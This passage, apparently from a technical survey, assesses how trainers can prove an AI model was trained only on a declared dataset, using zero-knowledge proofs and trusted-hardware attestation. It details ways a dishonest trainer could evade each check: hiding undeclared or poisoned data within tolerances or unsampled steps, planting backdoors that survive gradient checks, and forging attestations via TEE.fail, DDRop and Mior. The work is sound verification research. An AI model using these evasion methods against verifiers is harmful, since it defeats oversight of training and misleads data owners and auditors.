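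Verification time can also add up. VeriLoRA produces a set of proofs rather than a single proof, so checking 1,000 steps at 3.7 seconds each takes about an hour. Xia and colleagues measured up to 47 seconds per proof when they ran the system themselves, and at that speed the same check would take 13 hours. In both cases, checking the proof of a step takes longer than running the step, so a verifier who is allowed to see the data would do better to replay the run.

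How proving compares with ordinary training is less clear. Xia and colleagues say VeriLoRA's proving time of 122 to 249 seconds is about a thousand times as long as an ordinary step. In their own tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 38 to 253 seconds, depending on the length of the text, and they calculate an overhead of 5,000 to 11,100 times. The higher figure implies an ordinary step of about 23 milliseconds, but the Nvidia A100 they used needs at least 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone on the longest text, so their baseline may cover only part of the model. If an ordinary step takes a second, the overhead is closer to 200 times. The proving times are a safer basis for planning than any of these ratios.

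Proving every training step of a frontier model would be too expensive even if proving cost only 200 times as much as training. At that ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost $20 billion. At 1,000 times, it would cost $100 billion, and at the 500,000 times that Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated, it would cost $50 trillion. For runs of this size, a trainer has to prove sampled steps or a property of the finished model instead.

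Faster hardware will help, but probably by less than the advertised speedups. Of the 20 hardware accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on machine-learning models, none of which was a language model. Speeding up one operation also tends to leave another as the bottleneck. In the fine-tuning tests, opening the commitments to the base model took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the time to open the commitments to the intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds as the text got longer.

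### What the verifier still has to trust

In theory, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing, but only if the theory has been implemented correctly, and mistakes are easy to make. Sharma found and corrected a flaw in a verifier for linear regression, which did not check that the prediction errors in the proof were consistent with the labels. In the modified version of the inference prover zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, changing only the model's weights still produced a valid proof, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A verifier should therefore test the checking program on deliberately false proofs, including some with altered weights or examples from outside D.

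The commitments inside the proof can also fail. VeriLoRA and zkDL use elliptic-curve commitments, which are binding only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. Someone who could solve it, for example with a large enough quantum computer, could open one commitment to different numbers and so prove training steps that never happened. Some curve-based schemes also require someone to generate secret numbers during setup and then destroy them, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

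Hash-based commitments avoid elliptic curves and are thought to resist quantum computers. Xia and colleagues compared them with curve-based commitments on a single block of a language model. The hash-based version took 9.3 seconds to prove and 2.4 to verify, against about 14 and 6 for the curve-based ones, but its proof was about seven times larger. They used different finite fields, which may explain some of the difference. The survey found no hash-based prover that could run a large language model from start to finish, so a trainer who wants a proof for such a model today will probably have to use curve-based commitments.

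Relying on these curves has been less comfortable since Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement in December 2026, because outsiders cannot tell whether the unnamed weaknesses affect the curves. The two companies hold the unpublished methods and also train models, so they are among the trainers whose claims a verifier may want to check. An independent timestamp helps if a scheme breaks later, because it shows that the proof existed before the attack became known. The trainer should also keep the full training record so that they can prove the run again under another scheme.

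Models normally train in floating point, where the scale varies from number to number, but the proof uses fixed-point numbers. If the trainer releases exactly the weights that the fixed-point calculation produces, the proof applies to them in full, though the model may be slightly worse. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%.

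If the proof instead allows a tolerance, the verifier needs to compare it with the size of an honest update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* accepts each updated number within a tolerance of at least 0.003 by default. Its optimizer, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and 0.0001 is a common learning rate for adapters. If the tolerance applies to the weights themselves, as the formula suggests, it is about 30 times the size of an honest update, and a trainer could hide undeclared training inside it. The proofs did fail when the experimenters changed the learning rate, but the protocol checks that setting separately, so this test provides little evidence about the tolerance.

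Finally, the verifier has to inspect the program, since a proof is just as valid for one that adds 3 at the end. Sun and colleagues assume that both sides agree in advance on the network, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. The verifier should also confirm that the equations in the proof match the agreed program, since the trainer could have compiled a different one. The verifier needs to check the preprocessing too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* stores a hash of the preprocessing code with each example, which identifies the code but does not prove that the trainer ran it.

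## Cheaper proofs and what they leave out

When proving every training step is impractical, a trainer can prove a sample of the steps or a property of the finished weights. Developers have published several such systems as proofs of training or of data provenance, but some of them do not support the exclusivity claim at all. To check whether a system does, the verifier should ask for the exact equations its proof establishes, then try to satisfy them dishonestly.

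The one-weight model provides a quick test. The committed dataset D contains 2 and 4, but the trainer also used an undeclared 12, so the weight ended at 6 instead of 3. If this trainer can satisfy every equation in the proof, the proof does not show that the model was trained only on D.

### Proving a sample of a very large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system for the largest pre-training runs. The trainer publishes the joint hash of the specification, the dataset root and the root of the starting weights. The verifier then picks random examples from D. The trainer runs one full training step on these examples, starting from the committed weights, and proves that the examples belong to D and that the step followed the specification. The trainer cannot prepare this step in advance, because the verifier picks the examples after the commitment.

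This first proof ties the commitment to a program that actually runs, but it does not show where the starting weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that problem to a later extension.

During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step and links these roots in a hash chain. The verifier also commits to a secret random number. Once the chain is complete, the verifier signs its last link and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and entries that the trainer must prove. This prevents the trainer from knowing the checks in advance and the verifier from changing them afterwards.

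The trainer also has to keep enough data to answer the verifier. For a model with 405 billion parameters, storing the weights from just 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. A trainer who deletes older weights must either keep checkpoints from which to recompute them exactly or have the verifier check each stretch of the run before its weights are deleted. If the trainer cannot open a chosen entry, the verifier must reject the run rather than choose another entry.

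To answer a challenge, the trainer reruns the step and proves the chosen entries in zero knowledge. In the matrix product used earlier to explain sumcheck, the last entry of C was 50. The trainer would prove that the row (3, 4), the column (6, 8) and the 50 all match the committed roots, and that 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

Sumcheck would catch an error in any entry, but it does not work here because the design proves the floating-point arithmetic that the processors performed. Sumcheck tests a random mixture of the entries, which adds numbers in a different order, so rounding would make even a correctly computed product fail. Checking a sample of individual entries avoids this problem and doesn't require the trainer to convert the model to fixed-point numbers, but it can miss an error.

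### What the sample can miss

By default, the verifier checks 4,605 entries of each matrix product in a challenged step. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. This figure applies only to steps that the verifier has chosen to check.

Suppose the verifier challenges 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. If 1% of all steps are bad, the chance of missing every one is about 0.004%. But if only a few steps are bad, they are as likely to be missed as if the verifier had replayed 1% of the run, and checking more entries in the other steps doesn't change that. The four poisoned batches from the Pythia experiment would have a 96% chance of all going unnoticed.

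Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' example budget for a run of this length includes far fewer complete steps. It has 10,000 challenges to single operations, 500 to one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 to chains of six layers, and 10 to complete steps. They estimate the total at $326,000, or about 0.3% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. The ten complete steps have a 0.04% chance of including one of the four poisoned batches.

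The smaller challenges add little protection against undeclared data unless they trace the numbers back to D. The arithmetic is correct for a stolen document too, as it was for the undeclared 12. Only a comparison of the step's inputs with the committed dataset exposes it. For a trainer who uses α times as much data as D contains, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the chance of detection from Q randomly chosen inputs:

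P(caught) = 1 − α^(−Q)

If the trainer doubled the data, checking seven inputs gives the verifier a 99% chance of catching it. If the trainer added 10%, the verifier needs to check 49. For an addition as small as the 250 planted documents in the largest poisoning experiment, the verifier would need to check about 2.9 million. Checking only the inputs is also not enough, because the trainer could commit to the declared inputs and switch to numbers computed from other data one layer later.

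These weaknesses matter less for the design's first purpose, enforcing legal limits on training compute, because a trainer who far exceeds such a limit leaves many bad steps to find. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that claims about the content of the data need denser sampling.

### Why the design includes network taps

All the commitments described so far come from the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer could fabricate a consistent set of them for a computation that never took place, perhaps while the real machines trained a different model. They therefore want an independent device, called a tap, on the cables between the machines to hash the traffic.

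Large runs split the model across many machines, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The design makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable, so the declared step should produce the same traffic that the tap recorded. When a challenge covers a number that one machine sent to another, the trainer must show that the same number appears under both the trainer's root and the tap's.

Taps also make extra steps much easier to detect. If every step requires an exchange between machines, the verifier can compare the number of exchanges with the number of steps in the record. A trainer who adds four undeclared batches as extra steps to a declared run of 100,000 would produce exchanges for 100,004 steps and be certain to fail this check. But if the trainer replaces four declared batches with undeclared ones, the count stays the same and only the sample can catch the change.

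The taps do not record traffic between processors inside the same machine, or anything that happens on machines without a tap. A trainer could fine-tune a small model on a single machine without producing any traffic the taps would record. The verifier must therefore also check that the released weights match the last commitment in the chain.

The security analysis does not cover a tap that colludes with the trainer, so it matters who controls the tap. In the stronger version, the verifier installs their own device. The weaker version uses programmable network cards with signed software. Trainers could adopt these cards sooner, but an attacker might compromise them through the software or the supply chain. Engineers also have to work out how to match the recorded bytes to the model's numbers, because the standard communication software for Nvidia processors has no stable public format for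 the data it sends.

Hardware faults can also make an honest run fail the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size suffers between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a processor returns a wrong number without reporting a problem. An honest trainer who reruns such a step will get different results from the committed ones. If these errors fall in different steps, a 1% sample of steps would include between one and ten of them on average. Rejecting the run over these mismatches would punish an honest trainer, but excusing them would let a dishonest trainer blame the hardware too.

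### How far the design is from use

Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that overhead comes from making the arithmetic repeat exactly, which they measured at 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. The other figures are projections for a much larger model. In June 2026, they estimated that a first deployable version would take 36 months, until around the middle of 2029, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems.

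That version would not cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The last exclusion rules out some of the largest openly available models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, to be the riskiest milestone. They write that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters. This is wrong as stated, since Kaizen and zkDL had already proved training steps, including the backward pass, for networks with 10 million parameters. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that nobody has done it for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. That claim is consistent with the earlier work, because Kaizen and zkDL use fixed-point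 numbers, and VeriLoRA handles language models but trains only an adapter. The narrower gap is still serious because they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turned out to be infeasible.

### Proving a score

A trainer can avoid the cost of proving training steps by proving how well the finished model performs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a proof of training, but it proves only a score. The verifier and the trainer agree on a scoring rule, such as the loss on a text, and the trainer commits to the weights. Only then does the verifier choose the test texts. The trainer runs the model on them and proves

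score = rule(model with the committed weights, test texts)

The equation contains no dataset root, so a trainer whose weight is 6 can commit to the 6 and truthfully prove its score. A trainer who reached 3 by training on 1 and 5 gets the same score as one who trained on 2 and 4. Undeclared data may even raise the score, since a model trained on stolen medical textbooks will probably do better on medical questions. Liang and colleagues contrast their equation with one that ties a model to a committed dataset, and warn readers not to treat the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

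Leaving out the training means the proof requires much less computation. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds of proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

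Even when the weights are secret, proved scores can help a verifier refute a claim that a model was trained only on D. If a publisher has marked an article outside D with a secret random number, the verifier could request the model's loss on the article with the real number and with 99 alternatives. At the reported speeds, the 100 proofs would take roughly 70 to 100 minutes for one of the smaller models. The trainer could not substitute a model trained without the article, because they committed to the weights before seeing the test.

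### Proving that someone approved the data

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system that is easier to misread because it includes a dataset root. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of a dataset, and this description includes the dataset's Merkle root. The model provider fine-tunes a base model on the dataset and commits to the change in the weights. The provider then multiplies this change by a list of numbers derived from a hash and adds up the results to get a short fingerprint.

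With each answer, the provider proves the four relations in the table. In the example, the hospital has signed the root of 2 and 4, the base weight is 0, and the hash-derived number is 5. The provider has secretly trained on 2, 4 and 12.

| What the provider proves | What the dishonest provider submits |
|---|---|
| The authority signed the dataset's description | The hospital's genuine signature |
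| The fingerprint is the weight change times the hash-derived number | 30 = 6 × 5 |
| The weight change is the new weight minus the base weight | 6 = 6 − 0 |
| A hash covers the committed description, the question and the answer | A correctly computed hash |

All four relations hold, even though the provider used the 12. They would also hold if the provider had never opened the hospital's dataset, because no equation connects the 2 and the 4 to the weight change. The proof therefore supports neither the exclusivity claim nor the inclusion claim. It also doesn't show that the model produced the answer, since the provider can compute a valid hash for an answer from any source.

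This contradicts the paper's introduction, where Namazi and colleagues write that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Their security theorem covers much less, because they define a proof as forged only if it uses a dataset description that the authority never signed. By that definition, a provider who attaches a genuine signature to the wrong model has not broken the system.

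The short proving time is also a warning sign, because no method described so far could prove the reported training that quickly. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 examples, using each example three times. At the speeds reported for VeriLoRA, proving those 2,400 uses one at a time would take roughly 80 to 170 hours. Their paper gives 1.45 seconds for a 32-layer proof in one table and 122 seconds for the system in another.

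The verifier does get evidence that the hospital approved a dataset with a particular root. That helps in judging whether D is clean, which a proof of training cannot establish. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training, such as Kaizen, and a separate proof for each answer. In that combination, all the support for the exclusivity claim would have to come from the proof of training.

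### Proving that the weights fit the data

For some simple models, a proof about the finished weights can support the exclusivity claim without any record of the training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that the weights are close to the best possible weights for D. If D has only one best set of weights, it doesn't matter how the trainer found them.

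In the one-weight model, the best weight minimises the squared distance to the committed numbers:

```
loss(w)  = ½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 4)²
slope(w) = (w − 2) + (w − 4) = 2w − 6
```

The slope is zero at 3, the average, and changes by 2 for every unit w moves. The trainer who used the 12 has a weight of 6, where the slope is 6. The weight is therefore 6/2 = 3 units from the optimum, and this trainer cannot prove it is any closer.

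A trainer who reached a weight of 3 by training on 1 and 5 would pass. The exclusivity claim would be false about the training history, but the weight would be the same as if the trainer had used only D. Many verifiers would accept that, but a data owner who objects to the copying itself would not.

The same reasoning works with many weights if the loss is strongly convex. This means that the loss curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as a bowl with some curvature m > 0. For any two sets of weights u and v,

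loss(v) ≥ loss(u) + ∇loss(u)·(v − u) + (m/2)‖v − u‖²

where ∇loss is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Let w be the trainer's weights and w\* the optimum, where the gradient is zero. Applying the inequality once from w to w\* and once from w\* to w gives

```
loss(w*) ≥ loss(w) + ∇loss(w)·(w* − w) + (m/2)‖w − w*‖²
loss(w)  ≥ loss(w*) + (m/2)‖w − w*‖²
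```

Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves

m‖w − w\*‖² ≤ ∇loss(w)·(w − w\*) ≤ ‖∇loss(w)‖ × ‖w − w\*‖

The last step holds because the product of two vectors in this sense is never larger than the product of their lengths. Dividing by m‖w − w\*‖ gives the bound:

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇loss(w)‖ / m

The trainer can therefore bound the distance to the optimum without knowing where the optimum is. They commit to D and the weights, and prove in zero knowledge that the gradient on D is small. The size of this proof does not depend on how many training steps they ran.

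The curvature m is usually unknown, but many trainers already add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. If the rest of the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λ. The penalty also helps against backdoors. Suppose one weight matters only when a trigger appears in the input, and no example in D contains the trigger. That weight then affects the loss on D only through the penalty, so its best value is zero and a large value shows up in the gradient.

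Tan and colleagues tested the method on logistic regressions with up to about a million records. The proofs took between 13 minutes and just under five hours, and showed that every model was within 0.01 of the optimum. To allow for rounding, the proof tracks an upper and a lower limit for each number, so the true distance is no larger than the proved one. They also sampled 1,000 sets of weights within 0.01 of the optimum for each dataset. None of these changed a prediction for which the optimal model's probability was below 45% or above 55%.

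A proof of closeness to the optimum also makes it much harder for the trainer to get a convenient result by choosing the random seed, because the optimum does not depend on the seed. Tan and colleagues trained each model with 1,000 other seeds and compared the predictions with those of a reference model. On one dataset, 13.5% of the records that the reference model had classified confidently had their prediction reversed by at least one seed. A lender who wanted to reject a particular applicant could search for such a seed and still give a valid proof of every training step.

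### Why this fails for deep networks

Multiplying weights together, as deep networks do, is enough to break the bound. Consider a model that predicts a × b, where a and b are both weights, and should predict 5. With a penalty of λ = 1, the loss is

½(ab − 5)² + ½(a² + b²)

The loss has two equally good optima, one where both weights are 2 and one where both are −2. The gradient is also zero when both weights are 0, so the bound would put that model exactly at an optimum, but it is about 2.8 units from the nearest one and predicts 0 instead of 4. The penalty does not help because the first part of the loss is not convex.

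The two optima in this example make the same predictions, but two large networks can fit D equally well and still behave differently on inputs outside D. Undeclared data can determine which of them the trainer gets. A backdoor is the obvious danger, because it need not affect any example in D. The trainer could plant it first and then train on D until the gradient is small, which may weaken the backdoor without removing it, as in Pythia.

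A more basic problem is that trainers of large language models usually stop long before reaching any optimum, so even an honest trainer could not prove that the gradient is close to zero. Tan and colleagues note that convex formulations exist for some restricted neural networks, but accept that their method does not apply to the networks that Kaizen handles.

It could still be useful when a trainer leaves a large model unchanged and trains only a final layer on its outputs. A hospital might train such a layer to classify scans, using ordinary logistic regression. The hospital would also have to prove that the layer's inputs came from running the declared base model on D, and the exclusivity claim would cover only the final layer.

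## Trusted hardware that attests the data loader

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can cover every training step of a deep network while adding only a fraction of the computation used for training, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes hundreds of times as much computation as training. But with a TEE, the verifier no longer checks the arithmetic, and instead relies on the hardware to certify which program ran and on that program to report which data it read. This works only if nobody can forge the certificate, including the trainer, who is often in the best position to do so.

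### From launch to signed statement

For a job as large as training, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system and its programs in memory that the processor keeps encrypted. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. When the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware hashes the machine's software image and stores the result, called the launch measurement, where the software cannot change it. The software can later request an attestation report, which contains the launch measurement and a short field that the software fills in. The hardware signs both with a key that the verifier can trace back to the manufacturer.

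The GPUs that do most of the arithmetic need their own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for running AI on machines that someone else operates, describes how this works for Nvidia's chips. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number and measurements of its firmware, and the virtual machine compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. The processor and the GPU also agree on a key and encrypt everything they send each other.

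A launch measurement is only a hash, so the verifier has to know which program it belongs to. They need the source code and a build process that always produces the same image from it. If the code is a trade secret, an auditor can inspect it and publish the hash.

Suppose the published root covers 2 and 4. For each training example, the attested data loader does the following:

1. It works out from the seed which document comes next.
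2. It copies that document and its membership path from the disk into protected memory.
3. It recomputes the root from the copy and stops the run if the result differs from the published root.
4. It checks that the path leads to the right position in the tree, and stops the run if it does not.
5. It passes the copy to the training code.

An undeclared 12 has no valid path, so the run stops at the third step. Without the position check, a dishonest trainer could have the disk return the 2 twice, and the weight would end at 2. The loader must copy the document before hashing it, because a trainer who controls the disk could otherwise swap the document after the check. Each check takes well under a millisecond, even for a dataset of a billion documents.

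Long runs get interrupted, and protected memory does not survive a restart. The program therefore saves checkpoints to an ordinary disk and seals them by encrypting and authenticating them with a key that only the approved program can obtain. In ENCLAVEX, a key service running in a TEE releases keys only after checking reports from the virtual machine, the GPU and the application. A training system could protect its checkpoint keys in the same way.

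The seal also has to cover the dataset root, the seed and the step number. Otherwise the trainer could run the approved program on a dataset that contains only 12 and get a properly sealed weight of 12. If the trainer then resumed from that checkpoint under the root for 2 and 4, the final weight would be 6.

When the run is over, the program puts a single hash into the report:

```
launch measurement  = B
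field in the report = H(A ‖ C ‖ 1234 ‖ E)
```

As in the written-out exclusivity claim, A is the hash of the starting state, B identifies the program, C is the dataset root, 1234 is the seed and E is the hash of the final weights. The trainer publishes these values with the report, and anyone can check the signature. Linking E to the model that customers use still takes a separate check, such as attested answers.

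### What goes wrong if a part is missing

Each part of the procedure blocks a different way of getting a certificate for a weight of 6.

| Missing part | How the trainer certifies a 6 |
|---|---|
| Program | Run a modified program that reads 2, 4 and 12 but reports only 2 and 4 |
| Dataset root | Run the approved program on 2, 4 and 12, and say that the dataset was 2 and 4 |
| Starting state | Start at 12 with the counter at 2, then read 2 and 4 |
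| Final weights | Get a statement for an honest run that ended at 3 and attach it to the 6 |
| Sealed checkpoints | Stop after the 2, change the saved weight from 2 to 8, then resume with the 4 |
| GPU attestation | Use a rigged GPU that responds to the 4 with an update of 4 instead of 1 |

A trainer who wants to keep the training code secret may offer to attest only the data loader. The hardware certifies that the loader read 2 and 4 and passed them on. But the training code, which runs outside the TEE, can read a 12 from another file or discard the 2 and the 4. The attestation is true, but it supports neither the exclusivity claim nor the inclusion claim.

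Even when the hardware attests the whole program, data can get around the loader through a settings file, a network connection or a person who logs in. Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many data centres use to manage programs, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. They release keys only to the attested application, which keeps its secrets from the administrator. But for a claim about training data, the administrator may be the trainer, and the danger is that they change the weights. The verifier should therefore confirm that the image allows no logins and accepts outside input only through the loader's checks.

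An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the software after the hardware has measured it, a risk Chantasantitam and colleagues raised for attested answers. A dishonest trainer chooses the data, so they could hide an exploit in a document of D. The document would have a valid membership path and pass every check, and the exploit would then take over the program. Storing the dataset as plain text and reading it with a very simple program makes this harder.

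### Laminator, Atlas and PAL\*M

Laminator, published in 2024, was the first to apply this kind of attestation to properties of machine-learning models. It runs the training inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It hashes the training's inputs and outputs and includes the hashes in a signed report. All the computation has to stay inside the protected program on an ordinary processor, so Laminator suits small classifiers but not language models.

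*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the record to a model's whole history. The system hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of development, including the datasets, settings and weights, and signs a record of the stage with a key generated in the TEE. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, and all the records go into an append-only log. If every stage has a record, a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and then to the base model's data. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two fairly small language models, the system added less than 8% to training time. All three researchers work at Intel, which makes the TEE they used.

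Atlas has two weaknesses that matter for the exclusivity claim. It hashes the dataset file as a whole, so a trainer who controls the disk could let Atlas hash a file containing 2 and 4, then swap in one containing 2, 4 and 12 before training reads it. Its attestation also doesn't cover the GPU, where most training takes place.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) fixes both problems. It attests an Nvidia H100 GPU along with the Intel processor, and hashes each record as training reads it. It adds every record to a running total, including undeclared records, which the loader described above would refuse. The verifier then compares the total with the expected one.

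Since training reads the records in random order, the total must not depend on the order. PAL\*M turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime. Suppose the prime is 11 and the records 2, 4 and 12 become 3, 5 and 7. A run on 2 and 4, in either order, gives 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Adding the 12 gives 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which leaves 6. A run that skips the 4 leaves 3, so the total also supports the inclusion claim. The verifier has to know how many times the run should have read each record, because every reading adds another factor to the product.

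This running total is not a Merkle root, so the verifier also needs evidence that the total and the root cover the same data. PAL\*M can attest that the total and an ordinary hash of a dataset came from the same records, and the same approach should work for a Merkle root. Attesting the ordinary hash took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, so the whole collection would take about nine hours. The trainer needs to do this only once per dataset.

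PAL\*M's report on a training run covers the model's architecture, the data, the settings, the tokenizer and the final weights. It does not list the starting weights, although the report on a fine-tuning run does. So for a model trained from scratch, the verifier should check that the attested program generates the starting weights itself rather than loading them from a file.

PAL\*M can also attest dataset preprocessing, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* leaves unproven. It can attest quantization too, with a report that identifies the weights before and after. A certificate for the original weights then also covers the quantized ones.

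Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus with PAL\*M took 425 minutes instead of 401, which Chantasantitam and colleagues report as a 5.6% overhead. Fine-tuning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters took up to 2.3% longer. Most of the extra time went into the multiplications, at about 2.4 milliseconds per record. When the whole dataset fit into protected memory, a single hash was enough, and the overhead for GPT-2 fell to 0.01%. The baseline for all these figures is a machine already running in confidential mode, so they exclude the overhead of that mode.

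### The cost of confidential training

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential mode by running the same training jobs on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with and without protection on the processor and the GPUs. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so they have an interest in finding a low overhead.

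| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Their headline figure of 10% to 13% excludes the last row. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training, which is easy to follow here because the 8-bit version was slower even without protection.

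The arithmetic ran at full speed, and all the extra time came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Transfers from the processor to a GPU slowed far more, from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, but training on text moves little data this way. A batch of 4 million tokens is about 16 megabytes and arrives in 5 milliseconds. Loading an 84-gigabyte checkpoint onto one GPU takes 24 seconds instead of less than two, which hardly matters unless the run restarts often.

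Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, but PAL\*M took only about a second to get the reports from the processor and the GPU. Adding PAL\*M's 5.6% to the 13% for confidential mode gives roughly 20%, so a $10,000 training run would cost about $12,000. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different chips and models.

Neither team measured a run across several machines, which is how developers train the largest models. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data have to pass through the processors at both ends, over the slow encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting devices to remove this detour, but the hardware and drivers are not yet available on the system they tested. Until someone measures such a run, it would be a mistake to assume the 13% figure applies to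 it. PAL\*M also leaves training on several machines to future work. Each machine could report on its own share of the data, but researchers still have to work out what happens when a machine is compromised.

### When the trainer owns the machine

Chip makers designed TEEs to protect a customer from the operator of a rented machine. The customer wants the attestation to be truthful because their own secrets depend on it. A trainer making a claim about training data may own and operate the machine, write the software, and want the attestation to be false. In this case, the verifier needs protection but has no access to the machine. *Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for more flexible attestation, observes that current systems assume only two parties, the cloud provider and the owner of the virtual machine.

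Three recent attacks show how much this matters:

- **TEE.fail** (2025) needed physical access for about 15 minutes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the equipment as second-hand lab gear. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attackers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.
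- **DDRop** (2026) needed one brief visit to the machine, control of its host software and BIOS (the firmware that starts it), and $159 in parts, according to De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*. That price excludes labour and development, but they have published the designs.
- **Mior** (2026) needed no tampering with the hardware, and its discoverers describe it as software-only in *Mior* (2026). The attacker must control the BIOS, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and a device such as a graphics card, as The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains. A trainer with their own servers has all of these already.

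DDRop and Mior both let an attacker give one virtual machine the launch measurement of another. A dishonest trainer could run a program that reads stolen documents and present it as the approved program, with a genuine signature from the hardware. DDRop can do this even in the stronger of Intel TDX's two protection modes, because the trainer is attacking their own virtual machine.

The vendors do not intend to stop all of these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. A verifier who accepts an attestation from the trainer's own server room is therefore relying on protection that the manufacturers say they do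 not guarantee. Atlas and PAL\*M also exclude physical attacks. ENCLAVEX lists memory probing among the attacks it should withstand, but it relies on Intel TDX, which TEE.fail had defeated that way the year before.

Mior is different because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and plans to send server makers the platform update in December. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one recent processor and consider two older generations potentially affected. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse reports from machines without the fix. But if an AMD machine under the trainer's control attested a training run in June 2026, before the fix, the verifier cannot tell whether the trainer used Mior, and repeating the run on a patched machine may be the only way to find out.

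An attestation from the trainer's own machine is still worth more than a bare root. The loader stops honest mistakes, such as an engineer adding the wrong folder to the training data, which would otherwise make the exclusivity claim false without anyone knowing. It also makes deliberate fraud harder to excuse. A trainer who publishes a clean root and trains on something else may be able to blame confusion between teams, but a circuit board between a processor and its memory has to be installed deliberately, and the people who installed it could testify. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, takes a similar view of the technology in general. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence.

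### Keeping the hardware out of the trainer's reach

To prevent all three attacks, the machine must be at a site the trainer does not control, where they have no physical access. The trainer must also give up control of the host software, because Mior needs only that. Renting a virtual machine from a cloud provider normally meets both conditions. Renting an entire server may not, because the customer often installs the hypervisor and may be able to change the BIOS.

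Attestation identifies the software but not its location, so the verifier also needs to know that the report came from a machine at that site. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. An attacker could redirect such a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

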